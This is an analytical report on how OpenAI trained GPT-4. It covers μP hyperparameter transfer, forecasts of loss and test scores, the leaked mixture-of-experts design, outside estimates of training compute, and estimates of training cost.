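Yang and colleagues use a scheme called Maximal Update Parametrization, or μP, which has a separate rule for each kind of parameter that sets the size of its random starting values and its learning rate. With Adam, the usual training algorithm for language models, the learning rate for the middle layers falls in proportion to the width, while the rate for the embedding stays the same. If the large model is 16 times wider than the small one, its middle layers get a sixteenth of the learning rate. Every part of the model then changes at a similar pace, whatever the width, and the best overall learning rate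 stays nearly constant. Engineers can therefore tune the small model and copy its settings to the large one, a method called hyperparameter transfer.

The team first tried μP, which lets settings tuned on a small model be transferred to a larger one, on a German-to-English translation model with 40 million parameters. With the same compute, they could test either five combinations of settings on the model itself or 64 on a version a quarter as wide. They repeated each search 25 times. The median translation score was 35.33 with transfer and 35.00 with direct tuning, and transfer was also more consistent. When they copied settings from the small version without μP, training diverged, meaning the loss grew out of control.

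Their largest test used a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. They tuned the settings on a model 168 times smaller, with about 40 million parameters, then copied them to the large model. The tuning took 7% as much compute as the large model's pretraining. The large model reached a loss of 1.98 on text held back from training, while a second model of the same size, trained with GPT-3's original settings, reached 2.03. Across all the team's tests, the model with the copied settings did about as well as the published GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters, though on a few tests it did worse than the original 6.7-billion-parameter version.

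Yang and colleagues acknowledge two flaws in the comparison. They mistakenly gave the second model an older method of tracking the position of words. The tuned model's training also kept diverging because of numerical problems, so they trained it with 32-bit numbers and the other with 16-bit numbers. The difference of 0.05 in loss may therefore not come entirely from better settings. The experiment still shows that settings from a tiny model can work well in one 168 times larger, which is what mattered for a project like GPT-4.

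The method does not transfer settings that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely, because their best values depend on the amount of data. The theory covers changes in width, but the team had only experimental evidence for changes in the number of layers, where the size of the random starting values did not transfer well.

There is strong circumstantial evidence that OpenAI used μP for GPT-4. The paper came out in March 2022, probably shortly before the main run began. GPT-4's credits list five of its ten authors under "optimization & architecture": Igor Babuschkin, Szymon Sidor, David Farhi, Nick Ryder and Jakub Pachocki. Pachocki led the optimization work, and Sidor was his deputy. OpenAI also describes its optimization methods as having "very predictable behavior across multiple scales", which fits μP well.

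But the technical report never mentions μP, and it cites the μP paper only in a list of 34 earlier works. Some labs instead find the best learning rate for several small models and fit a scaling law to those values, as they do for the loss. OpenAI probably used μP or something derived from it, but this is an inference from names and dates.

### What OpenAI left out

The loss forecast extended a curve across a ten-thousandfold gap in compute, and outsiders have to take most of it on trust. OpenAI published a chart and the general formula, but not the values of a, b and c or a figure for the error. The chart gives compute only relative to GPT-4, so it doesn't show the size of the actual run. Nobody outside the company can repeat the test either, because the test text is OpenAI's private code.

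A percentage error would have been useful, but it can make a forecast look better than it is. In the invented example, GPT-4's loss is 1.30, of which 1.0 is irreducible. A forecast that got the remaining 0.30 wrong by 10% would miss by 0.03, a little over 2% of the total loss.

OpenAI made its published loss forecast after the run had started, and says only that it recorded the HumanEval predictions before the run ended. It presumably had earlier forecasts when it decided to spend the money, but it has not published them. It also does not say how many other results it tried to predict, and reporting only the best of many forecasts would make it look more accurate than it was. In its favor, OpenAI did report the miss on the easiest bucket and the reversal on Hindsight Neglect.

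An accurate forecast also does not show that OpenAI chose good settings. The curve predicts what one set of methods will produce with more compute, and a curve for worse methods could be just as accurate. *DataDecide* (2025), a study of how labs choose training data, similarly criticizes labs for testing their methods either by training one impressive large model or by predicting the results of a few large models, without finding out how other choices would have performed.

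In 2020 OpenAI researchers concluded from experiments on small models that a lab with more compute should use most of it to add parameters and much less to add training text. DeepMind's Chinchilla team found in 2022 that parameters and text should grow at the same rate. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the earlier rule had left a generation of models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, with too little training text for their size. Later researchers traced the disagreement to details of the small experiments, such as how gradually the learning rate rose at the start and whether the team had adjusted the settings for each model size.

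### Loss forecasts since GPT-4

Research since 2023 has mostly supported the idea that labs can forecast loss. The best public test comes from Marin, an open project that trains language models and releases the results. Its model page, *About Delphi*, describes a series of models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. The largest has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens. Marin forecast this model's loss from runs that used 300 times less compute, and published the forecast in advance. The actual loss was within 0.2% of the forecast.

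This is a smaller jump than OpenAI's ten-thousandfold jump, and the largest Delphi run used about a third of GPT-3's compute. But Marin committed publicly to its forecast and released the models, so other researchers can check the work. Marin's work makes OpenAI's claim more believable but doesn't confirm it across the full range.

Lourie and colleagues at Meta and New York University studied why other researchers had found scaling laws unreliable in small models. They used models with 4 million to 34 million parameters to forecast the loss of one with 268 million, and varied how many combinations of settings they tried at each size. With 4 combinations they could see no scaling law, and with 16 the results were too scattered to fit one. With 64 the curve was clear but its forecasts were poor, and they became accurate only with 256.

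Small models are more sensitive to their settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations of settings came close to the best achievable loss, while at 134 million the share was 28.1%. With only a few tries, the team might find good settings for one small model and miss them for another, and the points would no longer lie on a curve. Two other steps reduced the squared error of the forecasts. Choosing settings separately for each combination of model size and data halved it, and lowering the learning rate toward the end of each run cut it by 98%.

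These results support OpenAI's general approach of tuning small models thoroughly, which takes little compute, and then transferring the settings to the large model. They also suggest that small mistakes in transferred settings do less harm in a large model, though the study's largest model used thousands of times less training compute than any model OpenAI would have cared about in 2022. Lourie and colleagues warn that extending a curve compounds small errors even when the tuning is good. OpenAI has never said how many combinations of settings it tried on its small models.

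### Why test scores are harder to forecast

Forecasts of what a model can do have a worse record. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues traced part of the problem to how researchers score multiple-choice tests. They studied five model families on twelve such tests and followed each question from the model's raw probabilities to the final score.

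Scoring starts with the log probability that the model gives to the correct answer. On one science test, this correlated strongly with training compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. The next step divides the correct answer's probability by the total for all the options, to compare it with the wrong answers. After that step, the correlation was strong for only about 40% of the questions. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

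For example, suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 20% and the most likely wrong answer 10%, so it gets the question right. A larger model gives the correct answer 30% but that wrong answer 35%, so it gets the question wrong even though it is better at predicting the correct answer. To forecast the score, researchers would also have to forecast the probabilities of the wrong answers, which change less regularly as models grow.

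HumanEval avoids this problem because the model writes its own answer instead of choosing from a list. OpenAI had picked one of the more predictable kinds of test and a suitable measure, the log pass rate. Success there is weak evidence that the same method would have forecast GPT-4's score on the bar exam or MMLU, both of which rely at least partly on multiple-choice questions. Lourie and colleagues cite a 2025 study which found that as few as 39% of tasks improve reliably with scale.

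Researchers disagree about the best way around this. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the standard formulas for loss cannot accurately describe test scores. Its method first predicts an intermediate loss from the size of the model and its training data, then predicts the score from that loss. Marin also uses a two-step method to forecast Delphi's results on MMLU, HumanEval and a test of school mathematics.

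Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) take the opposite view. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, they found that a simple power law relates training compute directly to the logarithm of accuracy on several popular tests, provided that the number of training tokens per parameter stays fixed. Their direct forecasts were more accurate than two-step forecasts, in which errors from the first step carry over into the second. They tested models with up to 17 billion parameters. Keeping the token-to-parameter ratio fixed resembles OpenAI's practice of training its small models in the same way as GPT-4.

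Two-step forecasts also usually assume that the average loss is enough to predict every test score. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) questions this, because an average hides which tokens a model predicts well, and different tests may depend on different tokens. Lourie and colleagues, however, point to evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they were trained on the same data. If so, the loss determines what such a model will be able to do, even if nobody can yet work out those abilities from the loss.

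Forecasts get worse when they are applied to a different family of models. Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, fitted a formula to two sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and applied it to other models. For the largest Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, the forecasts were within about 3 percentage points of the actual scores on three kinds of task. For a small Google model, Gemma 2 2B, the forecast for common-sense questions was 26 points too low. Further training after pretraining also makes forecasting harder because, as *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes, it can change test scores substantially without changing the pretraining compute.

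The closest outside test of OpenAI's HumanEval method is *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025). The team based its formula on the one in the GPT-4 technical report but added a constant, as in the formula for loss. They used Pythia, a public family of eight models with up to 12 billion parameters, and 128 problems from each of two mathematics tests. They then left out the largest models' results and checked how well the smaller models' results predicted those of the model that took the most compute to train.

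Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues found that forecasts on school mathematics problems became reliable only when the smaller models included one with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. OpenAI reports success using models with a thousandth. Several differences in method may explain this. OpenAI sorted its problems by difficulty and removed the hardest, while Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues drew theirs at random. Many of their data points also came from models partway through training, before the learning rate had come down, and Lourie and colleagues found that using such snapshots makes loss forecasts much worse. OpenAI also trained its small models specifically to forecast the large one, which researchers who rely on public models usually cannot do.

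## Estimating the model's size and training compute from outside

On the day OpenAI released GPT-4, several researchers who had helped build it described their methods to Fortune (2023) in general terms but withheld the model's size, its exact training data and the number of chips used.

Outsiders can estimate GPT-4's training compute by calculating how much arithmetic the model needed, using the number of parameters and training tokens, or how much the chips performed, using their number, their speed and the length of the run. The usual figures for both calculations come from leaks.

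### What leaked, January to July 2023

The first hints came seven weeks before GPT-4's release, when Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis argued in *The AI Brick Wall* (2023) that dense models were about to become too expensive. GPT-3, PaLM and most other large models of the time were dense, meaning that every parameter takes part in processing every token. Patel estimated that a dense model with a trillion parameters would take about three months to train on 100,000 A100s. One ten times larger would take a hundred times as much compute, because by DeepMind's Chinchilla findings it should also be trained on ten times as much text. Patel wrote that OpenAI would use some of the known ways around this limit in GPT-4, but kept the details for paying subscribers.

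*The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI* (2023), published by Semafor on 24 March, gives GPT-4's size as 1 trillion parameters. The article is about Musk's break with OpenAI and mentions the figure in a single sentence. Semafor spoke to eight people familiar with the story but named no source for the figure, and OpenAI declined to comment.

In June George Hotz, the programmer known for first cracking the iPhone's security, gave a different account on a podcast, saying that GPT-4 consisted of eight experts with 220 billion parameters each. In their notes to the episode, Latent Space's *Commoditizing the Petaflop*, the hosts ask listeners not to obsess over this part because it is "mostly rumor". But Soumith Chintala, a founder of the machine learning software PyTorch, posted that he might have heard the same and that "no one wants to say it out loud". Eight times 220 billion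 is 1.76 trillion, but the blogger Matt Rickard gave the total for the same design as 1.2 trillion.

The most detailed leak was Patel and Wong's *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (2023), published on 10 July. They said they had gathered their information "from many sources" and named none. Most of the article was for subscribers only, but its contents were on Twitter and the text-sharing site Pastebin by the next day. Most people know them from summaries such as The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023). According to the leak, GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers, with 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, and each token uses two experts.

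| Date in 2023 | Source | Total parameters | Experts | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March | Semafor | 1 trillion | – | – |
| June | George Hotz | 1.76 trillion | 8 of 220 billion | – |
| 10 July | Patel and Wong | about 1.8 trillion | 16 of 111 billion, two per token | about 13 trillion |

Semafor's figure could be a loose rounding of the others, or wrong. The other two accounts are closer than they appear. Sixteen experts of 111 billion parameters each make 1.78 trillion, almost exactly Hotz's total, and the two experts that process a token have 222 billion between them, so Hotz's "220 billion" may be the size of a pair. Hotz also thought that GPT-4 improved each answer over 16 rounds, and 16 is the number of experts in the later leak. The two accounts look like one set of facts that people garbled as they passed it on. If so, Hotz's account shows that the information was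 circulating among engineers by June, but it isn't independent confirmation.

At least one detail of the July leak can't be right as stated. The leak lists Common Crawl and RefinedWeb as sources of the training data, with Twitter, Reddit, YouTube and textbooks as speculative additions. But a research institute in Abu Dhabi released RefinedWeb, a filtered collection of web pages, in June 2023, ten months after GPT-4 finished training. Perhaps a source described OpenAI's own filtered web text, and someone repeating the description called it RefinedWeb because that name was familiar. The mistake shows that some of the leak is guesswork, but it doesn't discredit the parameter count, which an engineer would be more likely to remember.

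### How a mixture of experts works

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. The attention part lets a token draw on information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward block then processes each token separately, and in a large model it contains most of the layer's parameters. A mixture of experts replaces the single feed-forward block with several, called experts, and adds a small network called a router.

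When a token reaches the layer, the router gives every expert a score and selects the ones with the highest scores. In the leaked design it selects two. The layer runs the token through those two and combines their outputs:

y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x),

where x is the list of numbers that represents the token, E₁(x) and E₂(x) are the outputs of the chosen experts, and g₁ and g₂ are weights that the router calculates from its scores. If it strongly prefers the first expert, the weights might be 0.8 and 0.2. The other fourteen experts do no work on this token. The next layer has its own router and its own experts, so the token may take a quite different route there.

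In the usual version of the design, the experts are parts of a single model, trained together with the routers, and nobody assigns them subjects. The word "expert" is therefore misleading, and press accounts often added to the confusion by describing GPT-4 as eight models joined together, which suggests one for law, one for French and so on. Chintala's post did describe experts trained on different data or tasks, but that would be a less common variant.

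Adding experts gives a model more parameters to store what it learns without increasing the compute needed per token, because each token still passes through only two experts. In the leaked design, a token uses about 280 billion of the 1.8 trillion parameters. The two experts account for 222 billion of these, leaving roughly 58 billion for attention and the other parts that every token uses.

The design also has drawbacks. Chips must hold all the experts in memory, including those idle at any given moment. The experts usually sit on different chips, so tokens have to travel between them in every layer. Routers can also send most tokens to a few experts and leave the others poorly trained, so engineers must add a penalty to the loss to spread the work. Google had already dealt with such problems in its Switch Transformer, and the basic idea of dividing work among experts was about thirty years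 old.

### Why the design would suit a product

OpenAI trained GPT-4 once, but it has to run the model every time a customer asks for an answer. Patel and Wong argue that running the model costs several times as much as training it, and that this explains the model's design.

A chatbot has to write at least as fast as its users read, which is about 250 words a minute for most people and as many as 1,000 for some. Patel and Wong allow two tokens a word, which gives a target of 8 to 33 tokens a second. For every token a dense model writes, the chips must read every parameter from memory. A trillion parameters take up a terabyte even at one byte each, so 33 tokens a second means reading 33 terabytes a second. Eight H100s, the successors to the A100, can together read about 27 terabytes a second, and real systems fall well short of that. Patel and Wong also estimate that at 20 tokens a second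 the chips would use less than 5% of their peak speed, because they would spend nearly all their time waiting for memory. In practice, such a system could handle a model with at most around 300 billion parameters in its feed-forward blocks.

OpenAI was serving GPT-4 at reading speed on the older A100s. Patel and Wong estimated that it had more than a trillion parameters, and a model that large could generate text that fast only if each token used a fraction of them. The leaked design has 222 billion parameters in the two experts chosen for each token, which would be below Patel and Wong's limit on parameters used per token at that speed.

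This argument is strongest for a single user. Companies process many users' requests together, so that the chips can read the parameters once for all of them. A mixture of experts sends different tokens in such a batch to different experts. If 32 tokens each go to two of 16 experts, with every expert equally likely, the chance that a particular expert is unused is only about 1%, so the chips read almost the whole model anyway. The design still saves arithmetic, but much of the saving in memory traffic disappears.

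The leaked details of how OpenAI ran the model are consistent with this account. At two bytes per parameter, the model would fill at least 45 of the larger A100s, and OpenAI reportedly spread it over 128, in 16 groups of eight. Running it reportedly cost three times as much as running the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, though each token needed only 1.6 times the arithmetic. The difference was reportedly due to larger clusters and less efficient use of the chips. A dense model of 1.8 trillion parameters would have needed ten times GPT-3's arithmetic per token.

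### Calculating the compute by size and by hardware

The first calculation uses the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. In a mixture of experts, only the active parameters count, because the others do no arithmetic on that token:

C ≈ 6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion ≈ 2.18 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Using the full 1.8 trillion parameters by mistake gives 1.4 × 10²⁶, which is more than six times too high. The 13 trillion tokens can include repeated passages, because training on a passage twice takes twice the compute. According to the leak, the model was also trained on a further 2 trillion tokens for image input. If that training used all 280 billion active parameters, it would add about 15% to the compute, which the standard estimate leaves out.

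The second calculation starts from the machines:

C = number of chips × running time × peak speed × utilization.

According to the leak, OpenAI used about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days, at roughly 34% utilization. Each A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second, so 25,000 have a combined peak of 7.8 × 10¹⁸. Over 95 days, or 8.2 million seconds, that comes to 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations. At 34% utilization, the run would have used 2.18 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the first calculation to three digits.

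A utilization of 34% is low but believable. Patel put the ceiling for A100s in 2022 at about 60%. Meta's engineers reached 47% at their best with OPT-175B, and Google reached 46.2% with PaLM on its own chips. Google also reported 57.8% for PaLM, but that figure includes the recalculation of discarded results. The lower figure is the right kind for this formula because the rule of 6 FLOP doesn't count recalculation. A mixture of experts moves more data between chips than a dense model does, and the reported failures would have lowered GPT-4's utilization further.

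### Why the two results agree

Two methods that give the same answer would normally be good evidence for it. Here the agreement shows very little. All the inputs come from one leak, and utilization isn't independent of the others. To find it, engineers divide the useful arithmetic by what the chips could have done at full speed:

utilization = (6 × N × D) / (number of chips × running time × peak speed),

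where N is the number of active parameters. Anyone who puts this value into the hardware formula gets 6 × N × D back, whatever the number of chips. Suppose OpenAI had really used half as many tokens, 6.5 trillion. The utilization would come out at 17%, and the two methods would agree just as neatly on 1.09 × 10²⁵ FLOP. So the match rules out a slip in the arithmetic and not much else.

SemiAnalysis later lowered its chip count for GPT-4. Its article on clusters of 100,000 chips gave the training compute as about 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP on around 20,000 A100s, again over 90 to 100 days. With a fifth fewer chips and the old utilization of 34%, the total would have fallen to about 1.7 × 10²⁵. Keeping it at 2.15 × 10²⁵ requires utilization of about 42%. The total stayed the same despite the lower chip count, which suggests that SemiAnalysis had always calculated it from the parameter and token counts.

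A better test would use facts from outside the leak. OpenAI's and Brockman's dates allow a run of up to about five months. Bloomberg's "tens of thousands" of A100s is a count from March 2023, so the run may have used fewer. Published utilization figures for large models in 2022 go up to just under 50%. A small run of 10,000 chips for 90 days at 30% utilization would have used 0.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a large run of 30,000 chips for 150 days at 50% would have used 6 × 10²⁵. The leaked total is about three times the low figure and a third of the high one. These limits are loose and partly a matter of judgment, but they make a total of 10²⁴ or 10²⁶ hard to believe. They also count against a dense trillion-parameter model trained on as much text as the Chinchilla scaling rule recommends, since that would have taken about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

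Two companies have made statements that fit the leak. Inflection, an American AI startup, said it had trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute. If Inflection-2.5 took about 10²⁵ FLOP, as outsiders assume, GPT-4 took about 2.5 × 10²⁵. In a March 2024 keynote, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described a GPT model with 1.8 trillion parameters that took 25,000 A100s three to five months to train. Nvidia made the chips, so Huang was well placed to know. But both companies spoke after the leak had spread, and either could have been repeating it.

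In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, who had led GPT-4's pretraining and was by then OpenAI's chief scientist, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which charts the company's pretraining losses going back to GPT-3.5. Outsiders can't estimate a model's compute from its loss alone. They would also need the constants of the scaling law, with a separate set for each generation of training methods.

### Epoch AI's estimate

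Researchers most often cite Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, calculated it from the training hardware and the length of the run, and labels it "low-precision". OpenAI has published neither input, so the estimate is presumably a careful version of the second calculation above, based on the same leak.

Epoch AI's table gives no error range for GPT-4's training compute, but other entries give an idea of how uncertain the figure is. Epoch labels its figure for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B "high-precision" because Meta published the model's parameter and token counts, from which anyone can estimate the compute. For GPT-4o, about which OpenAI disclosed as little as it had about GPT-4, Epoch gave a range of 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 10% chance that the true value was below it and a 10% chance that it was above. A similar degree of uncertainty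 seems right for GPT-4.

For many models, outsiders have no leak to use, so Epoch estimates training compute from test scores. For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute to models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that matches the unknown model's score. The estimate is the median across the tests. When Epoch tried the method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and sometimes by much more. For the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, against a true value of 1.0 × 10²⁴. The errors arise partly because training methods improve, so a newer model needs less compute to get the same score. A leak that gives parameters, tokens, chips and days of training is fairly good evidence by comparison, even with its faults.

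### Compared with GPT-3 and later models

Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took about 67 times as much compute as GPT-3. Patel and Wong wrote that OpenAI had wanted a hundredfold increase. If the leak is right, most of the growth came from training on more tokens, because active parameters rose only 1.6-fold, from 175 billion to 280 billion, while training tokens rose 43-fold, from 300 billion to 13 trillion. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter and GPT-4 on about 46 per active parameter, more than twice the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla. Patel and Wong think it makes sense to exceed that ratio for any model a company plans to sell, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

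OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from smaller models, the largest of which used one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. If Epoch's estimate is right, that model used about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 1% of what GPT-3 took.

Later models have passed GPT-4 by varying amounts. The estimates for those released after it are Epoch's:

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | GPT-4 = 1 | Epoch's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
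| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 0.015 | – |
| PaLM | 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 0.12 | – |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1 | low-precision |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 | high-precision |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 3 | low-precision |
| Grok-3 | 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 22 | high-precision |

By mid-2025 Epoch had identified 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and another 22 that might have been. The European Union's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models above that threshold pose systemic risks, and gives their developers extra duties. GPT-4's training compute would be about twice the threshold, and even the low end of a fivefold range would be close to it.

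Compute has not risen with every new model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less than it had used for GPT-4.5. That comparison covers only the final training run, and the total for GPT-5 was probably higher once experiments are included. The estimate for GPT-4 also covers only the final run, so it leaves out the trial run on GPT-3.5 and all the small models OpenAI trained along the way.

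Data centers have grown much faster than most training runs. In December 2025, Lee calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs of GPT-4's size every month, or about 70 in the time the original took. Lee expected the Colossus 2 site in Tennessee to more than double those numbers by the end of 2026, and another Microsoft site, in Wisconsin, to reach more than 225 runs a month by the end of 2027. The record capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Labs divide that capacity among many experiments, training runs and serving customers, so it is a poor guide to the size of any one model.

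Anthropic gave an unusually direct figure on 4 December 2026, when its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) noted that some of these models set new performance records. On Epoch's figure for GPT-4, they took less than five times its compute and are far more capable. Kaplan credits better algorithms for most of the progress.

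Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's compute had typically been too high. Some outsiders have begun to correct theirs. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on LessWrong, cites a clarification that Anthropic's limit includes the reinforcement learning after pretraining. Vladimir Nesov had guessed that the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In a reply to the thread, Nesov lowered an estimate of their active parameters from 650 billion to 450 billion, but added that Anthropic's largest models could still be above 10²⁶ FLOP, since Kaplan's statement covers only "most" of them.

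## Working out what GPT-4 cost

OpenAI has never published what it spent on GPT-4. Outside estimates range from $40 million to $800 million, mostly because people include different costs. Some estimate how much value the chips lost during the final training run. Others estimate the cost of renting the same chips, add experiments and salaries, or give the price of the whole machine.

Most estimates of GPT-4's training cost start from the same leak as the compute estimates. According to the leak, the run used 25,000 A100s for 95 days, which comes to 57 million chip-hours. Any error in that number carries over into the dollar figures.

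### The $40 million estimate

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), a study by Epoch AI and Stanford University, gives the lowest figure. The figure is an amortized cost, which includes only the part of the hardware's value that the run used up. In the same way, a builder who uses a truck for a three-month job could count only the value the truck loses in that time.

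AI chips lose value mainly because newer ones do more work for the same money. Cottier and colleagues use a rate, r, of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. This means that a dollar buys about 38% more computing each year, so an old chip keeps about 72% of its value. They ignore breakdowns because Nvidia covers faulty chips under warranty. Their method has two steps:

starting value = purchase price / exp(t × r × ln 10)

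amortized cost ≈ starting value × (training hours / 8,760) × r × ln 10,

where t is the number of years between the chip's delivery and the start of the run, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. With r at 0.14, r × ln 10 is 0.322. For one A100 in the GPT-4 run, the sums are:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the chip with its share of server and network | $15,000 × 1.66 × 1.23 | $30,600 |
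| Value when the run began | $30,600 / exp(1.73 × 0.322) | $17,500 |
| Value lost during the run | $17,500 × (2,280 / 8,760) × 0.322 | $1,470 |

The factor of 1.66 is the price of a complete eight-chip server divided by the price of eight bare chips, and the factor of 1.23 adds the cost of the network between servers. The A100 went on sale in May 2020, and Cottier and colleagues allow 90 days for delivery. If the run lasted 95 days and ended on 8 August 2022, it began 1.73 years after those 90 days were over.

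Electricity adds little to the cost. Cottier and colleagues assume that the hardware draws 75% of its maximum power on average, and they add 10% for cooling and power distribution in a data center like Microsoft's. If each chip's share of the server draws at most 0.8 kilowatts and power costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, electricity for 95 days costs about $120 a chip. That brings the total to about $1,590 a chip, or just under $40 million for 25,000 chips. This total matches the published figure, so the study must have used about the same chip count and duration as the leak.

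By this method, the chips had lost 43% of their value before the run started, and GPT-4's cost includes none of that loss. But Microsoft added chips to its clusters gradually, and some may have been nearly new. By 2022 the price of an A100 had fallen to $12,500. If Microsoft had bought all 25,000 at that price just before the run, the same formula would give about $57 million.

The result is less sensitive to the rate of depreciation. With a faster rate, the chips are worth less at the start but lose a larger share of their value during the run, and the two effects partly cancel. Across all the models in the study, raising the rate r to 0.18 increased the cost estimates by 10% on average, and lowering it to 0.10 reduced them by 15%. For models trained on chips like these, Cottier and colleagues give a 90% range of 0.3 to 4 times the estimate, which is $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4.

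### Renting the chips instead

A simpler method is to multiply the chip-hours by the hourly price of renting a chip from a cloud company. Stanford and Epoch AI did this for the 2024 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, and put GPT-4 at over $78 million, according to the data-chart site Voronoi. The 2025 edition gives $79 million after adjusting for inflation, according to Visual Capitalist's *Charted*. For 57 million chip-hours, $78 million is about $1.37 an hour. The Index used cloud estimates by Cottier and colleagues, who normally took the price for a three-year commitment because they had found that cloud companies often charge much less than their list prices.

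SemiAnalysis's July 2023 leak put the cost of the training run at $63 million, assuming each chip cost $1 an hour. At that price, 25,000 chips running for 95 days would cost $57 million, and the run would have to last 105 days to reach $63 million. With the 20,000 chips given in SemiAnalysis's later article, 95 days would cost $46 million. The assumed price affects the estimate more than these differences in chip count and run length do, and $1 looks like a round number chosen for convenience.

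A summary of the Epoch study, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), explains that cloud prices overstate the cost of many leading models because the developers often own their hardware. On average, the cloud method gives figures about twice as high as the amortized method. But OpenAI trained GPT-4 on Microsoft's machines, so the $40 million is closer to what the run cost Microsoft, and a rental figure is closer to what OpenAI would have paid as a customer. OpenAI may have had a special price as Microsoft's partner, but neither company has disclosed one.

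Cottier and colleagues tested both methods on models whose costs were known. Meta's engineers recorded a cost of about $2,500 an hour in their logbook for OPT-175B, or $1.98 million for 793.5 hours. The cloud method gave $1.5 million and the amortized method $0.7 million. For BLOOM, the final run likely cost about $1.2 million. The amortized estimate of under $1 million was closer than the cloud estimate of $2 million.

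Meta's figure is useful for estimating GPT-4's cost because it is a real customer's record of the price for the same kind of chip in the same cloud, only a few months earlier. The price was $2,500 an hour for 992 chips, or about $2.52 per chip-hour. At that rate, GPT-4's 57 million chip-hours would have cost $144 million. OpenAI was a much larger customer and probably paid less.

The choice of method can change which model looks more expensive. The amortized method puts GPT-4 at $40 million and Google's Gemini Ultra, from December 2023, at $30 million. At cloud prices, Gemini Ultra costs $192 million, more than twice as much as GPT-4. Google designs its own chips, which Cottier and colleagues estimate cost it about $5,000 each, while outside customers pay Google's rental prices.

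### Altman's "more than" $100 million

The only figure from inside OpenAI comes from a remark Sam Altman made at an MIT event in April 2023. Asked about a figure of $100 million that was already circulating, he said GPT-4 had cost more than that but did not elaborate, according to TechSpot's *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. He also said at the event that the era of ever-larger models was ending, and Fortune (2023) relayed a suggestion that cost was one reason.

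Altman knew what OpenAI had paid, but he gave only a lower limit and did not say what it included. Meyer (2024), in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*, called the figure vague. If Altman meant the final run alone, OpenAI paid more than $1.75 per chip-hour, which is quite possible given Meta's rate. He could also have meant the whole project, including experiments and perhaps salaries, in which case the hourly price could have been much lower. Either way, his remark makes it hard to treat $40 million or $63 million as OpenAI's full bill for GPT-4.

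### Adding experiments and staff

A lab also pays for small models, failed runs, tests and the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Cottier and colleagues estimate that all of this together with the final run takes between 1.2 and 4 times as much compute as the final run alone, with a median of 2.2. They based the range on a handful of other projects:

- OpenAI's smaller versions of GPT-3 took 14% as much compute as the main model. The true total for GPT-3 must be higher, because this leaves out failures and other experiments.
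- Meta's team put the total cost of OPT-175B at roughly twice that of the main run.
- BLOOM's final run took 37% of the energy used in its project, which implies a factor of about 2.7.
- One estimate for Meta's AI work as a whole was one part experiments to two parts training.

The upper limit of 4 allows for several large experiments before the final run. The adjustment raises the amortized cost of GPT-4's hardware to about $90 million.

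It is unclear what would have doubled GPT-4's compute. A training run the size of GPT-3's takes only about 1.5% as much compute as GPT-4's, so ten of them would add 15%, and the models behind OpenAI's loss forecast were far smaller still. For the total to reach 2.2 times the final run, OpenAI would have needed a great many small experiments or a few very large ones. Neither is unlikely over two years, but OpenAI has not described any large experiment apart from GPT-3.5.

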